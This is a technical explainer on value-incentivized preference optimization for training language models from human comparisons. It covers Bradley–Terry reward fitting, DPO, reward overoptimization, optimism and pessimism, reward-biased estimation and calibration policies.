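# Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization: Pessimism and Optimism from One Signed Value Term

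## Learning a reward from comparisons, and how it goes wrong

Value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) is a method for training large language models on human judgments about which of two answers is better. Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024) proposed it in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* to address a problem common to all such training. The number of judgments is finite, so any estimate of human preferences drawn from them is partly wrong, and training can magnify the errors. VPO adds one term to the usual training objective, and the sign of that term depends on whether the developer can collect more judgments.

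The wider practice is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a language model already trained to predict text and tuned on example answers. They collect comparisons between pairs of answers, fit a numerical score to the comparisons, and adjust the model so that its answers score well.

### From comparisons to a reward

A prompt x is the text given to a language model, and a response y is the complete text the model returns. This report treats a language model as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt, called a policy and written π(y|x). In each comparison, an annotator (a person, or sometimes another model) reads a prompt with two responses and picks the better one.

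The usual link between these choices and a score is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general. It assigns each response a hidden score r\*(x, y), the true reward, and makes the annotator's choice a matter of chance:

P(y1 preferred to y2 | x) = σ(r\*(x, y1) − r\*(x, y2)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns the difference between two responses' rewards into the probability that an annotator prefers one to the other. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of one unit gives 73%, and a lead of three units gives 95%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. The reward therefore has no natural zero point, which is harmless here but will matter for VPO.

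Nobody observes r\*. What developers have is a dataset D of comparisons, each with a preferred response y₊ and a rejected response y₋. They look for the reward r under which those choices were most probable, which means minimizing the preference loss:

ℓ(r, D) = −Σ log σ(r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋)).

The sum runs over all comparisons in D. A comparison adds almost nothing to the sum when the preferred response has a much higher reward under r, log 2 (about 0.69) when the two rewards are equal, and increasingly more as the rejected response's reward rises above the preferred one's. The r that minimizes the sum is called the maximum-likelihood estimate.

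### From a reward to a policy

Given a reward, one could simply look for the policy with the highest average reward. In practice developers also penalize the policy for moving away from the model they started with, the reference policy π_ref. The quantity they maximize is the KL-regularized value:

J(r, π) = E[r(x, y)] − β · E[KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))].

Both averages run over prompts, and the first also runs over responses drawn from π. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses from π, of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π concentrates on responses that π_ref rarely produces. The positive number β sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence.

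This maximization has an exact solution:

π_r(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(r, x), where Z(r, x) = Σ π_ref(y′|x) · exp(r(x, y′)/β).

The normalizer Z sums over every possible response y′ so that the probabilities add up to one. Written in terms of π_r, J for a single prompt equals β log Z(r, x) − β KL(π ‖ π_r). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is never positive and is zero only when π = π_r, so π_r maximizes J.

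Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 under π_ref and rewards 0 and 1, respectively. With β = 0.5, the best policy raises the probability of the second response from 10% to about 45%. With β = 0.1, the probability rises above 99.9%. A small β thus lets a modest difference in reward override the starting model almost completely, even if that difference is not real.

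### Direct preference optimization

For a language model, computing Z would mean summing over all texts that the model could write. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around this. Taking logarithms in the formula for π_r and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π_r(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(r, x).

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt. Since the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, Z cancels, and the preference loss becomes a function of the policy alone:

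−Σ log σ(β log(π(y₊|x)/π_ref(y₊|x)) − β log(π(y₋|x)/π_ref(y₋|x))).

Minimizing this loss over π is direct preference optimization (DPO). It needs no separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The reward is instead β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), called the implicit reward. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with more weight on comparisons that the implicit reward currently ranks incorrectly.

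Rafailov and colleagues average the loss over comparisons, whereas Cen and colleagues sum it. This choice does not affect the solution for plain DPO, but once the objective includes a second term, the same coefficient gives that term a different relative weight under the two conventions.

### Maximizing an estimate selects its errors

Everything so far assumes that r is the true reward. With finite data, r is only an estimate, equal to the true reward plus some error, and maximizing it tends to select responses that it overrates.

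*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives the simplest version of the argument. Suppose the estimated reward is the sum of the true reward and independent noise, both normally distributed. A response with a high estimated reward then has, on average, only a fraction of its apparent advantage over the average response. That fraction is the variance of the true reward divided by the total variance. If the noise and the true reward have equal variance, a response that appears two units better than average is on average one unit better. More data reduces the noise and therefore the shortfall.

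In this simple model, the true reward still rises with the estimate, so further optimization is wasteful but never harmful. Gao and colleagues got worse results in their experiments. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimized policies against the smaller models. As the policy moved away from its starting point, the true reward (the large model's score) rose and then fell, while the estimated reward kept rising. This decline in true reward is called overoptimization. It implies that the errors are more harmful than independent normal noise. They may, for example, be largest on unusual responses.

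Optimization changes which responses the policy produces, and the new ones may be rare or absent in the comparisons, as the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with three responses a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the dataset contains one comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever b has probability zero and a has any positive probability. The comparison doesn't involve c, so a policy that splits its probability evenly between a and c minimizes the loss. Its average true reward is 0.5, lower than the reference policy's 0.675.

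The same problem occurs at realistic scale. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related losses at seven values of β. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell as the policies moved further from the reference. With a weak penalty (small β), quality peaked in most runs within the first quarter of one pass through the data. Dropping the separate reward model evidently does not remove the problem, because DPO still implicitly fits a reward.

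The KL penalty in J partly addresses this problem by keeping the policy near responses that the reference model would produce. But it penalizes distance from the reference policy, which is only loosely related to how much the comparisons reveal about a response. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty acted much like stopping training early. It did not improve the true reward achieved at a given distance, although they caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

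Collecting more comparisons of the same kind helps only slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) studied how much M comparisons can increase true reward when the policy may move a KL distance of at most K from the reference. They proved that, in a model with normally distributed rewards, the gain can grow no faster than √min(log M, K), whatever method is used to learn from the data. In their experiments, where a 70-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences, the results closely fit √(log M) as the dataset grew from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, though log M fit about equally well for their smallest reward models. Over that range, √(log M) rises by only about 40%. The proof assumes that the pairs are chosen without any knowledge of the rewards, so it does not cover the online setting, where new comparisons can be chosen based on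 earlier ones and which might do better.

### A better response that nobody tries

In online training, the developer keeps collecting comparisons, which partly solves the problem. If the current policy favors an overrated response, that response appears in the next batch, annotators reject it, and its estimated reward drops.

An underrated response gets no such correction. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual online version of DPO as passive exploration, in which the algorithm draws both responses from the current policy, adds the annotator's choice to the data, and refits. If the reference policy gives the best response a tiny probability, the response may never come up. One with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in 500,000 pairs. Without a comparison, the algorithm has no evidence for raising the response's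 probability, so its estimate stays wrong.

### Pessimism and optimism

The theory of sequential decision-making has one standard approach for offline learning and another for online learning. Both start from a range of plausible rewards instead of a single estimate. Pessimism means choosing the policy by a low but plausible estimate of its value. It suits offline learning, where the dataset is fixed and no new data can correct an overestimate. Optimism means choosing the policy by a high but plausible estimate. It suits online learning, where the learner can try a response with a high estimate and either find that it is good or collect comparisons that lower the estimate.

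The gain from pessimism can be large. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) constructs a problem with only four responses in which always picking the response with the highest maximum-likelihood reward loses at least 0.1 in expected reward, at every sample size above one. With high probability, a pessimistic rule's loss on the same problem shrinks like one over the square root of the number of comparisons.

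Their explicitly pessimistic rule assumes that the reward is linear, a weighted sum of fixed numerical features of the prompt and response. The plausible weights then form an ellipsoid around the estimated weights, narrow in directions that the comparisons cover well and wide in directions that they don't. A policy's worst-case value is simply its estimated value minus a penalty for how poorly the data cover the features of its responses.

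None of this carries over easily to a neural network, because the features change during training and the networks that fit the data about equally well do not form an ellipsoid or any other shape that one can search for its worst member. Zhu and colleagues concede that their algorithm may not be directly implementable in this case, and Cen and colleagues cite this difficulty as a key reason earlier preference methods used neither optimism nor pessimism.

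The most common approximation is an ensemble, in which several reward models are trained separately and their disagreement serves as a measure of uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists the usual pessimistic ways of combining their scores, such as taking the lowest, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) describes ensembles as requiring too much compute for online training of large models. *RewardUQ* (2026), an ETH Zurich comparison of four common methods for estimating uncertainty, found that none was best throughout. The ranking changed with the dataset, the size of the model and the model from which training started.

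Explicit uncertainty estimates can still be useful at scale. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) attached an ensemble of 100 small networks to one shared reward model, which added under 5% more parameters. They sent the pairs on which the ensemble disagreed most to annotators simulated by a separate reward model. With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, a 9-billion-parameter model matched the result of offline training on 200,000. Part of the gain came from training online, but such ensembles clearly can guide exploration. However, the true reward is not guaranteed to lie within the range of their estimates.

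Cen and colleagues therefore ask whether one can get the benefits of optimism and pessimism in a language model without constructing the range of plausible rewards, using a method that is as simple to train as DPO and still has provable guarantees. They propose VPO, which shifts the reward estimate itself up or down according to the value that the best policy for that reward would obtain.

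## Adding the value term and choosing its sign

VPO keeps the preference loss of ordinary reward fitting and adds one quantity to it, the value term:

J\*(r) = max over π of J(r, π).

This is the KL-regularized value that the best policy would reach if r were the true reward. Cen and colleagues then choose the reward r̂ that minimizes

ℓ(r, D) − s · α · J\*(r),

and train the policy π̂ that is best for r̂. The strength α is a positive number. The sign s is +1 online and −1 offline. Setting α to zero gives back the maximum-likelihood estimate.

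The signs are easy to confuse because ℓ is a negative log-likelihood. Online VPO minimizes ℓ minus the value term. Multiplying this objective by −1 turns the problem into maximizing the log-likelihood plus the value term.

| Setting | s | Minimize | Equivalently, maximize | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online | +1 | ℓ(r, D) − αJ\*(r) | log-likelihood + αJ\*(r) | Optimism |
| Offline | −1 | ℓ(r, D) + αJ\*(r) | log-likelihood − αJ\*(r) | Pessimism |

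No reward fits the data better than the maximum-likelihood estimate, so a different reward can improve the objective only through the value term. Online, J\*(r̂) is therefore at least as high as J\* at the maximum-likelihood estimate, and offline it is at most as high. In both cases, the preference loss rises by at most α times the change in J\*.

### A two-response example

A small case shows what the term does to an estimate. Suppose a prompt has two responses, a and b, each with probability one half under the reference policy, and β = 1. Comparisons reveal only the difference between the two rewards, so let a have reward 0 and b have reward r. The value term is then log((1 + e^r)/2). If b won k of n comparisons with a, the preference loss is n log(1 + e^r) − kr. Up to a constant, the VPO objective is

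(n − sα) log(1 + e^r) − kr,

which has its minimum where σ(r) = k/(n − sα).

Here σ(r) is both the estimated probability that b beats a and the probability that the trained policy gives to b. Maximum likelihood estimates it as k/n. Optimism has the same effect as removing α of b's losses from the data, and pessimism has the same effect as adding α losses. With α = 2 and 4 wins in 10 comparisons, the estimate is 40% under maximum likelihood, 50% under optimism and 33% under pessimism. With 400 wins in 1,000 comparisons and the same α, the optimistic and pessimistic estimates are 40.1% and 39.9%. The term's effect therefore shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, without an explicit measure of uncertainty.

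If b has lost fewer than α comparisons, the optimistic objective keeps falling as r grows, so the estimate grows without bound. The theory therefore needs a limit on the reward. With that limit, optimism gives a response with no comparisons the highest reward allowed, and pessimism gives it the lowest.

### What each sign guarantees

Two inequalities follow directly from the definition of r̂, provided that the true reward r\* is among the candidates. Since r̂ minimizes the objective, r\* cannot have a lower value of it. Online, this means

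ℓ(r̂, D) − αJ\*(r̂) ≤ ℓ(r\*, D) − αJ\*(r\*),

and rearranging gives

J\*(r\*) − J\*(r̂) ≤ [ℓ(r\*, D) − ℓ(r̂, D)]/α.

Offline, the value terms enter with a plus, and the same step gives the mirror image:

J\*(r̂) − J\*(r\*) ≤ [ℓ(r\*, D) − ℓ(r̂, D)]/α.

So the optimistic estimate cannot put the best achievable value far below the truth, and the pessimistic estimate cannot put it far above.

How far depends on the right-hand side, which is the same in both cases. The difference in brackets measures how much better r̂ fits the data than the true reward does. It can be positive because a fitted reward also fits noise in the sample, but it cannot be large. For a finite set of candidate rewards, Cen and colleagues show in their online analysis that with probability 1 − δ the difference is at most 2 log(|R|/δ), where |R| is the number of candidates. This bound does not depend on the number of comparisons.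 With a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 34, so α = 100 would keep the undershoot below 0.34. A larger α tightens the limit on the undershoot but worsens the fit.

Both inequalities are one-sided. The optimistic estimate may still be far too high and the pessimistic one far too low. To see why that is tolerable, split the value that the trained policy loses relative to the best policy into two parts:

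J\*(r\*) − J(r\*, π̂) = [J\*(r\*) − J\*(r̂)] + [J(r̂, π̂) − J(r\*, π̂)].

The first bracket is positive when r̂ understates the best achievable value, and the second is positive when r̂ overstates the value of π̂, the policy derived from r̂. The KL penalties in the second bracket cancel, leaving the average of r̂ − r\* over π̂'s responses.

In the online setting, the optimistic sign keeps the first bracket small. The second bracket may be large, but it is an error about the policy's own responses. Annotators compare those responses in the next round, so the new data can correct the error.

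The sign is reversed offline because there is no next round. The offline inequality is not sufficient by itself, because it compares the best values under two rewards and does not include the true value of π̂. Cen and colleagues supply the missing step with a saddle-point argument. Pessimism also has a drawback, which affects the first bracket. A good response that the comparisons barely cover may get too low a reward, and the policy will then miss it.

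The wrong sign is harmful in both settings. On a fixed dataset, optimism worsens overestimates of the reward for poorly covered responses. In online training, pessimism lowers the estimated reward of rarely tried responses, so the policy produces them even less often and the comparisons that might raise that estimate are never collected.

### Why maximum likelihood settles too low

The optimistic half of the idea comes from control theory. *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains* (Kumar and Becker, 1982) considers a system that moves randomly between states, with probabilities that depend on the controller's actions and on an unknown parameter θ. The goal is to maximize the long-run average reward.

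The obvious approach is to compute the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ at each step and take the action that would be best if the estimate were right. *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning* (Mete, Singh and colleagues, 2020) traces the early results. Petr Mandl proved in 1974 that this approach works if any two parameters predict different outcomes for every action in every state. This condition fails even for a choice between two slot machines, because playing one reveals nothing about the other. Vivek Borkar and Pravin Varaiya showed in 1979 that without the condition, the estimates settle on a parameter that correctly predicts the results of the actions the controller keeps taking but may be wrong about all the others.

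Kumar and Becker noticed that the resulting error has a direction. Hung, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits*, set out the argument in three steps. Write θ∞ for the parameter on which the estimates settle, π∞ for the policy that is best for it, and θ\* for the truth. Let J(θ, π) now stand for the long-run average reward of π under θ, and J\*(θ) for the highest such reward. Then

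J\*(θ∞) = J(θ∞, π∞) = J(θ\*, π∞) ≤ J\*(θ\*).

The first equality holds because π∞ is best for θ∞. The second holds because θ∞ correctly predicts everything that happens under π∞. The inequality holds because no policy can beat the true optimum. When maximum likelihood learns from feedback on its own decisions, it can therefore settle on a parameter whose best reward is too low, but never too high.

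Suppose two slot machines pay 0.5 and 0.8 on average. If the better machine pays badly at first and its estimate drops to 0.3, the controller switches to the other machine, whose estimate settles near 0.5, and stays there. An estimate of 0.9 for the better machine would be corrected, because the controller would keep playing it and collecting data. The same asymmetry explains why passive online DPO can overlook a good response that its policy almost never produces.

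Kumar and Becker's remedy was to bias the estimate the other way. They multiplied the likelihood by an increasing function of J\*(θ), raised to a power α(t) that depends on the time t. After taking logarithms, and with an exponential as the increasing function, the controller maximizes

log-likelihood of the observations so far + α(t) · J\*(θ).

This is the objective of online VPO with observed transitions in place of comparisons. The method, now known as reward-biased maximum likelihood estimation, requires α(t) → ∞ and α(t)/t → 0. The second condition makes the bias negligible relative to the accumulated evidence, so the estimates still predict the results of the controller's own actions and J\*(θ∞) ≤ J\*(θ\*) still holds. The first keeps the bias strong enough to ensure that J\*(θ∞) ≥ J\*(θ\*). The two values are therefore equal, so π∞ is optimal for the true system.

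The two-response example shows why each condition is needed. Suppose annotators compare every response from the policy with a, and b truly beats a 70% of the time. Under plain maximum likelihood, if b loses its first comparison, its probability drops to zero and the policy never produces it again. With α fixed at 2.5, three losses at the start, which happen 2.7% of the time, have the same effect. If α keeps growing, it eventually exceeds three and the policy produces b again. But α must grow more slowly than the data. If it were always half the number of comparisons, a response that wins 30% of the time would keep an estimated win rate of about 60% forever.

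### From long-run averages to regret

Kumar and Becker's guarantee covers only the long-run average, so the controller can waste any amount of time that is small relative to the total. Regret, the usual measure today, is the total value lost over T rounds compared with always using the best policy. The confidence-bound methods that followed Lai and Robbins's 1985 work had regret bounds, but reward biasing had none until its revival began around 2019.

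Liu, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration Through Reward Biasing*, started with the multi-armed bandit, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average payoffs. For normally distributed payoffs, the biased estimate reduces to a simple rule: pick the option with the highest

observed average + α(t)/(2N),

where N is how often the learner has tried that option. The second part comes out of the maximization. With unit-variance noise, raising an option's assumed payoff θ above its observed average p earns α(t)θ from the bias and costs N(θ − p)²/2 in log-likelihood. The best θ is p + α(t)/N, and the net result, divided by α(t), is p + α(t)/(2N). The standard upper-confidence-bound rule instead adds √(2 log t/N), which someone has to derive from a confidence interval. Both bonuses shrink as N grows, though the one from reward biasing shrinks faster.

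With α(t) proportional to log t, the regret grows like log T, which is the best possible order. For normal payoffs, the proof requires the constant of proportionality to be at least 256σ²/Δ, where σ² bounds the variance and Δ is the gap between the best and second-best options. Since Δ is not known in advance, the paper has the learner estimate it along the way. The difficulty of choosing α is general, even though the objective needs no confidence interval.

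Later work extended the analysis to richer problems. Hung and colleagues studied payoffs that are linear in known features and proved regret of order √T log T with α(t) = √t. Mete and colleagues proved regret of order log T for systems with finitely many states and actions, although the α(t) in their proof again depends on the gap between the best and second-best policies, and on the smallest nonzero transition probability. In *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Neural Contextual Bandits*, Hung and Hsieh (2022) modeled payoffs with neural networks and proved regret of order √T up to logarithmic factors. Their proof relies on very wide networks, which behave almost linearly in their parameters during training, so the result provides little evidence about language models in ordinary use.

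The most direct ancestor of VPO is Maximize to Explore (MEX), which Liu, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Maximize to Explore*, designed for general reinforcement learning. A hypothesis f may be a model of the environment or an estimate of how much reward each action leads to. In each episode, MEX picks the f that maximizes

(best value under f) − η · (loss of f on past data),

and the learner then collects data with a policy based on f. Dividing the online VPO objective by α gives the same form with η = 1/α, so a large η in MEX means weak exploration.

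For general hypothesis classes, MEX's regret over K episodes is bounded by a term that grows as √K, multiplied by factors for episode length, the size of the class and its generalized eluder coefficient. This coefficient measures how badly a hypothesis that fits past data can still predict what its own policy will encounter. The proof uses an η chosen in advance, proportional to 1/√K when the coefficient is fixed. MEX's single objective has nearly the same form as Kumar and Becker's older rule, as Hung and colleagues state it. The MEX paper presents the objective as a departure because it describes Kumar and Becker as estimating the model and optimizing the policy separately. The advance over the older rule is the finite-time guarantee for general classes, together with deep-network versions that outperformed standard baselines on simulated robot tasks with sparse rewards.

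### Preferences and the pessimistic sign

In May 2024, Cen and colleagues applied this device to language models. They used comparisons as data, so the likelihood comes from the Bradley–Terry model, and they made the sign of the value term a choice. The earlier methods in this line all favor high values because they learn online. VPO also covers learning from a fixed dataset, where it subtracts the value from the log-likelihood.

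Cen and colleagues describe VPO as the first extension of reward-biased estimation to human feedback and to offline learning. They share that claim with three papers, which they acknowledge as concurrent work. *Self-Exploring Language Models*, by Zhang, Yu and colleagues, tested a similar optimistic method in experiments. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (XPO) proved regret bounds for another. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* introduced a pessimistic counterpart for fixed data, Regularized Preference Optimization (RPO). According to Cen and colleagues, all three amount to VPO with different calibration policies. A calibration policy is the fixed distribution of responses whose average reward counts as zero. VPO adds a single objective that covers both signs of the value term.

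### Games and actor-critic methods

Three VPO authors have since worked on the optimistic sign in settings beyond language models. *Incentivize without Bonus* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) studies games in which several players learn at once. Simply favoring models with a high value does not work in a game where one player's gain is the other's loss, because a model that is optimistic for one player is pessimistic for the other.

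The VMG algorithm first computes an equilibrium of the currently estimated game, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating. It then refits the payoffs by least squares with an added term that favors models in which the players would gain by deviating from that pair. Each player tries its best deviation under the new model while the other keeps to the equilibrium, and the algorithm adds the results to the data. For two-player games whose payoffs have d unknown parameters, the regret is of order d√T. MEX also has a version for such games, but it treats the two players differently and has to solve an entire game inside each update.

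In *Exploration from a Primal-Dual Lens*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2025) address a practical defect of MEX. In the version of MEX that estimates how much reward each action leads to, evaluating the objective requires finding the best action under every candidate estimate, so one optimization sits inside another. They point out that the deep-learning implementation avoids this by departing from the stated objective, which makes it hard to tell how much of the implementation's success is due to the value term.

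They also offer an explanation of where the term comes from. It starts with maximizing value subject to the Bellman optimality equation, which requires the estimated value of each action to equal its immediate reward plus the best value obtainable afterwards. Only the true values satisfy this equation everywhere, so the maximization has no effect. Replacing the strict constraint with a penalty computed from the collected data gives the MEX objective. Where data are missing, the penalty does not constrain the estimates, so the maximization can push them up.

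The value-incentivized actor-critic (VAC) replaces the optimality equation with the corresponding equation for an explicit policy. It trains the policy and the value estimate together on one objective, with no inner search for the best action. For problems with d linear features and episodes of H steps, its regret over T episodes is of order dH²√T up to logarithmic factors. Neither of the 2025 papers reports experiments, so the practical benefit of both algorithms remains open.

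VPO avoids the nested search because the KL penalty gives the best policy for any reward a closed form. J\*(r) is therefore the average of β log Z(r, x) over prompts.

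## Fixing the reward's zero point

The average of β log Z(r, x) depends on how high the rewards are, whereas comparisons reveal only how far apart they are. Adding an amount c(x) to the reward of every response to prompt x therefore leaves the preference loss unchanged. The best policy also stays the same, because the factor exp(c(x)/β) appears both in π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) and in its sum Z(r, x), and cancels. The value term, however, moves:

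J\*(r + c) = J\*(r) + E[c(x)],

where the average runs over prompts. Raising all rewards together therefore lowers the online objective, ℓ − αJ\*, without limit. With α = 1, adding 10 to every reward lowers the objective by 10 and does nothing to the policy. A neural reward model could achieve this by changing one constant in its last layer. Offline, the objective ℓ + αJ\* falls without limit as all rewards fall together. Neither objective has a minimum. Since the same shift works for any reward, even one that contradicts the comparisons, the raw term gives no reason to prefer one policy to another.

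The older reward-biasing methods for slot machines did not have this problem, because observed payoffs determine the level of the rewards. Assuming that every machine pays 10 more than it does would contradict every payoff seen so far. The two-response example avoided the problem by setting a's reward to 0, but VPO needs a general rule.

### The calibration policy

Cen and colleagues fix the zero point with the calibration policy, π_cal. They consider only rewards that satisfy

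E_cal[r] = 0,

where E_cal averages over prompts and over responses drawn from π_cal. One condition is enough for all prompts together, even though c(x) can differ from prompt to prompt, because J\* depends on the shift only through its average. It remains possible to raise all rewards by 5 on half of the prompts and lower them by 5 on the other half, but this changes neither the loss, nor the policy, nor the value.

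The condition does not rule out the true reward's predictions, because subtracting that reward's average under π_cal gives a reward that meets the condition and predicts the same comparisons. A narrow class of rewards might not contain this shifted reward. For example, the theory of Cen and colleagues uses rewards that are linear in fixed features, and subtracting a constant can give a reward outside that class. Subtracting from each feature its average under π_cal fixes this, because every reward in the class then averages zero under π_cal.

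RPO, the concurrent method for fixed datasets, reaches the same result by subtraction. Liu and colleagues take the expected reward of the policy minus that of a "baseline policy", on the grounds that comparisons carry information only about differences. The two remedies are equivalent. Given any reward r, the shifted reward r − E_cal[r] satisfies VPO's condition, has the same preference loss, and has the value J\*(r) − E_cal[r]. Minimizing VPO's objective over the restricted class is therefore the same as minimizing

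ℓ(r, D) − s · α · (J\*(r) − E_cal[r])

over all rewards, with RPO's baseline policy in the role of π_cal. The quantity in parentheses, the calibrated value, does not change when c(x) is added. The tutorial *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still restricts the class of rewards. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, build the subtraction into the value itself. Yuejie Chi is also an author of VPO, so this is the more recent formulation from within the same group.

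The calibrated value is also easier to interpret than J\*. It is the margin by which the best policy would beat π_cal if r were the true reward, minus the KL penalty. Optimism favors rewards that allow a large improvement on π_cal, and pessimism favors rewards that allow only a small one. The choice of π_cal therefore affects which rewards are favored, as well as setting the zero point.

To see how much more, raise the reward of a single response y to a prompt by a small amount ε. For that prompt, J\* rises by ε · π_r(y|x), because the best policy produces y with that probability. The average under π_cal rises by ε · π_cal(y|x). The calibrated value therefore changes by

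ε · (π_r(y|x) − π_cal(y|x)).

Optimism raises a response's reward if the current best policy produces it more often than π_cal does, and lowers it if the policy produces it less often. Pessimism does the reverse, which pulls the policy toward π_cal. The comparisons limit these changes where they contain information. Elsewhere, π_cal determines the outcome.

### Three responses, one never compared

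Suppose a prompt has three responses, a, b and c, each with probability one third under the reference policy, and β = 1. Annotators compared a with b four times and preferred a three times. Nobody compared c with anything.

Maximum likelihood sets r(a) − r(b) to log 3, about 1.10, so the policy makes a's probability three times b's. It does not determine the probability of c. The policies (0.75, 0.25, 0) and (0.03, 0.01, 0.96) over (a, b, c) fit the data equally well.

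Adding the value term with a very small α leaves the ratio of a to b at 3 and determines only c's probability. If π_cal is the reference policy, the three rewards sum to zero. Under pessimism, the term stops changing r(c) when π(c) equals π_cal(c), which is one third. The policy is then about (0.50, 0.17, 0.33), with rewards of about 0.50, −0.60 and 0.10. A larger α leaves c's probability unchanged but brings the probabilities of a and b closer together. At α = 1, the policy is about (0.48, 0.19, 0.33).

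Under optimism, the objective has no minimizer. As r(c) grows, r(a) and r(b) must fall to keep the sum at zero, but the value still grows roughly as fast as r(c), and no comparison limits that growth. If every reward must lie between −2 and 2, r(c) rises to 2 and the policy becomes about (0.08, 0.03, 0.90). Almost every new response would then be c, and the next comparisons would show whether its high reward is accurate.

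The table shows the same calculation for other calibration policies. The limits on the rewards are the same, and α is again close to zero. Some rows add up to slightly more than one because of rounding.

| Calibration policy | Pessimism: π(a), π(b), π(c) | Optimism: π(a), π(b), π(c) |
|---|---|---|
| None, only the limits of −2 and 2 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.43, 0.14, 0.43 |
| a, b and c equally (the reference policy) | 0.50, 0.17, 0.33 | 0.08, 0.03, 0.90 |
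| a and b equally | 0.71, 0.24, 0.06 | 0.18, 0.06, 0.76 |
| c only | 0.26, 0.09, 0.65 | 0.68, 0.23, 0.09 |

When π_cal puts probability only on a and b, c behaves as the theory of optimism and pessimism suggests an unknown response should. Since π_cal(c) is zero, pessimism always pushes r(c) down and optimism always pushes it up, in proportion to π(c). Without a limit on the rewards, pessimism drives π(c) toward zero and the policy toward (0.75, 0.25, 0). RPO has the same effect in the earlier example from Liu and colleagues. In that example, plain DPO could leave half the probability on an unseen response, but RPO with the preferred response a as the baseline puts all the probability on a.

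If π_cal puts all its weight on c, the effects of the two signs are swapped. The calibrated value now measures the improvement over c, so pessimism lowers the estimated advantage of a and b until they seem hardly better than c, and the policy produces c most of the time. Optimism raises that estimate, and the policy almost never produces c. The mathematics is as valid as before, but improvement is now measured against a response the data contain no information about.

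A limit on the rewards can stop the inflation even without calibration, as in the first row, because it keeps all rewards from rising together indefinitely. But the rule it imposes is arbitrary. Optimism raises c only until it ties with a at the upper limit, and pessimism lowers c only until it ties with b at the lower limit.

Calibrating to the reference policy has a further weakness under optimism. As r(c) varies, the calibrated value has a minimum of about 0.10 and rises in both directions, because a very bad c would also leave much room for improvement over a policy that produces it a third of the time. For example, a policy with one adjustable score per response, trained from the reference in small steps with plain DPO, reaches about (0.52, 0.17, 0.30). The share of c is now slightly below one third, so adding optimism pushes it further down, and training ends near (0.73, 0.24, 0.02)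 at the lower limit. Small steps from the reference lead away from the better optimum, where c has a 90% share. Calibrating to a and b avoids this problem, because optimism then pushes c's share up from any starting point.

### Does the value term cancel out?

Li, Oh and Li (2025) argue in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* that the optimistic term, as formulated in VPO and *Self-Exploring Language Models*, cannot produce optimism. According to their lemma, fitting a reward by maximum likelihood leads to the same set of policies as fitting it with the added bonus max over π of J(r, π). If this applied to VPO, its online version would be equivalent to plain DPO.

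Their proof has two steps. It first replaces the inner maximum with its closed form, which for each prompt is

β log E_ref[exp(r(x, y)/β)],

where E_ref averages over responses from the reference policy. This is β log Z(r, x). It then replaces r with the implicit reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)). The bonus becomes β log E_ref[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)], and since the probabilities under π sum to one, this is β log 1 = 0. Only the DPO loss remains.

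The zero point matters in the second step, which drops β log Z(r, x) from the reward. Rafailov and colleagues could safely drop this term from the preference loss when they derived DPO, but in the value term it is the entire quantity of interest. Dropping it shifts every reward so that its best achievable value is zero. All rewards then have the same value, so the bonus cannot distinguish between them.

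So the lemma concerns the uncalibrated term, and even there its wording needs qualification. Over an unrestricted class of rewards, the objective with the bonus has no minimizer, so the "same set of policies" exists only after the substitution has fixed the zero point. But the underlying criticism is sound, because a value bonus without a meaningful zero point provides no incentive to explore, and computing J\* from DPO's implicit reward adds a constant to the loss.

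The lemma does not apply to VPO as Cen and colleagues define it, because they minimize only over rewards with E_cal[r] = 0. This restriction gives all rewards the same zero point, set by a distribution that does not depend on the reward. Li and colleagues omit the restriction when they state the objective. The three-response example shows that their lemma does not extend to the calibrated term. Maximum likelihood allows any value of π(c), but the calibrated term selects one value, which differs between the two signs.

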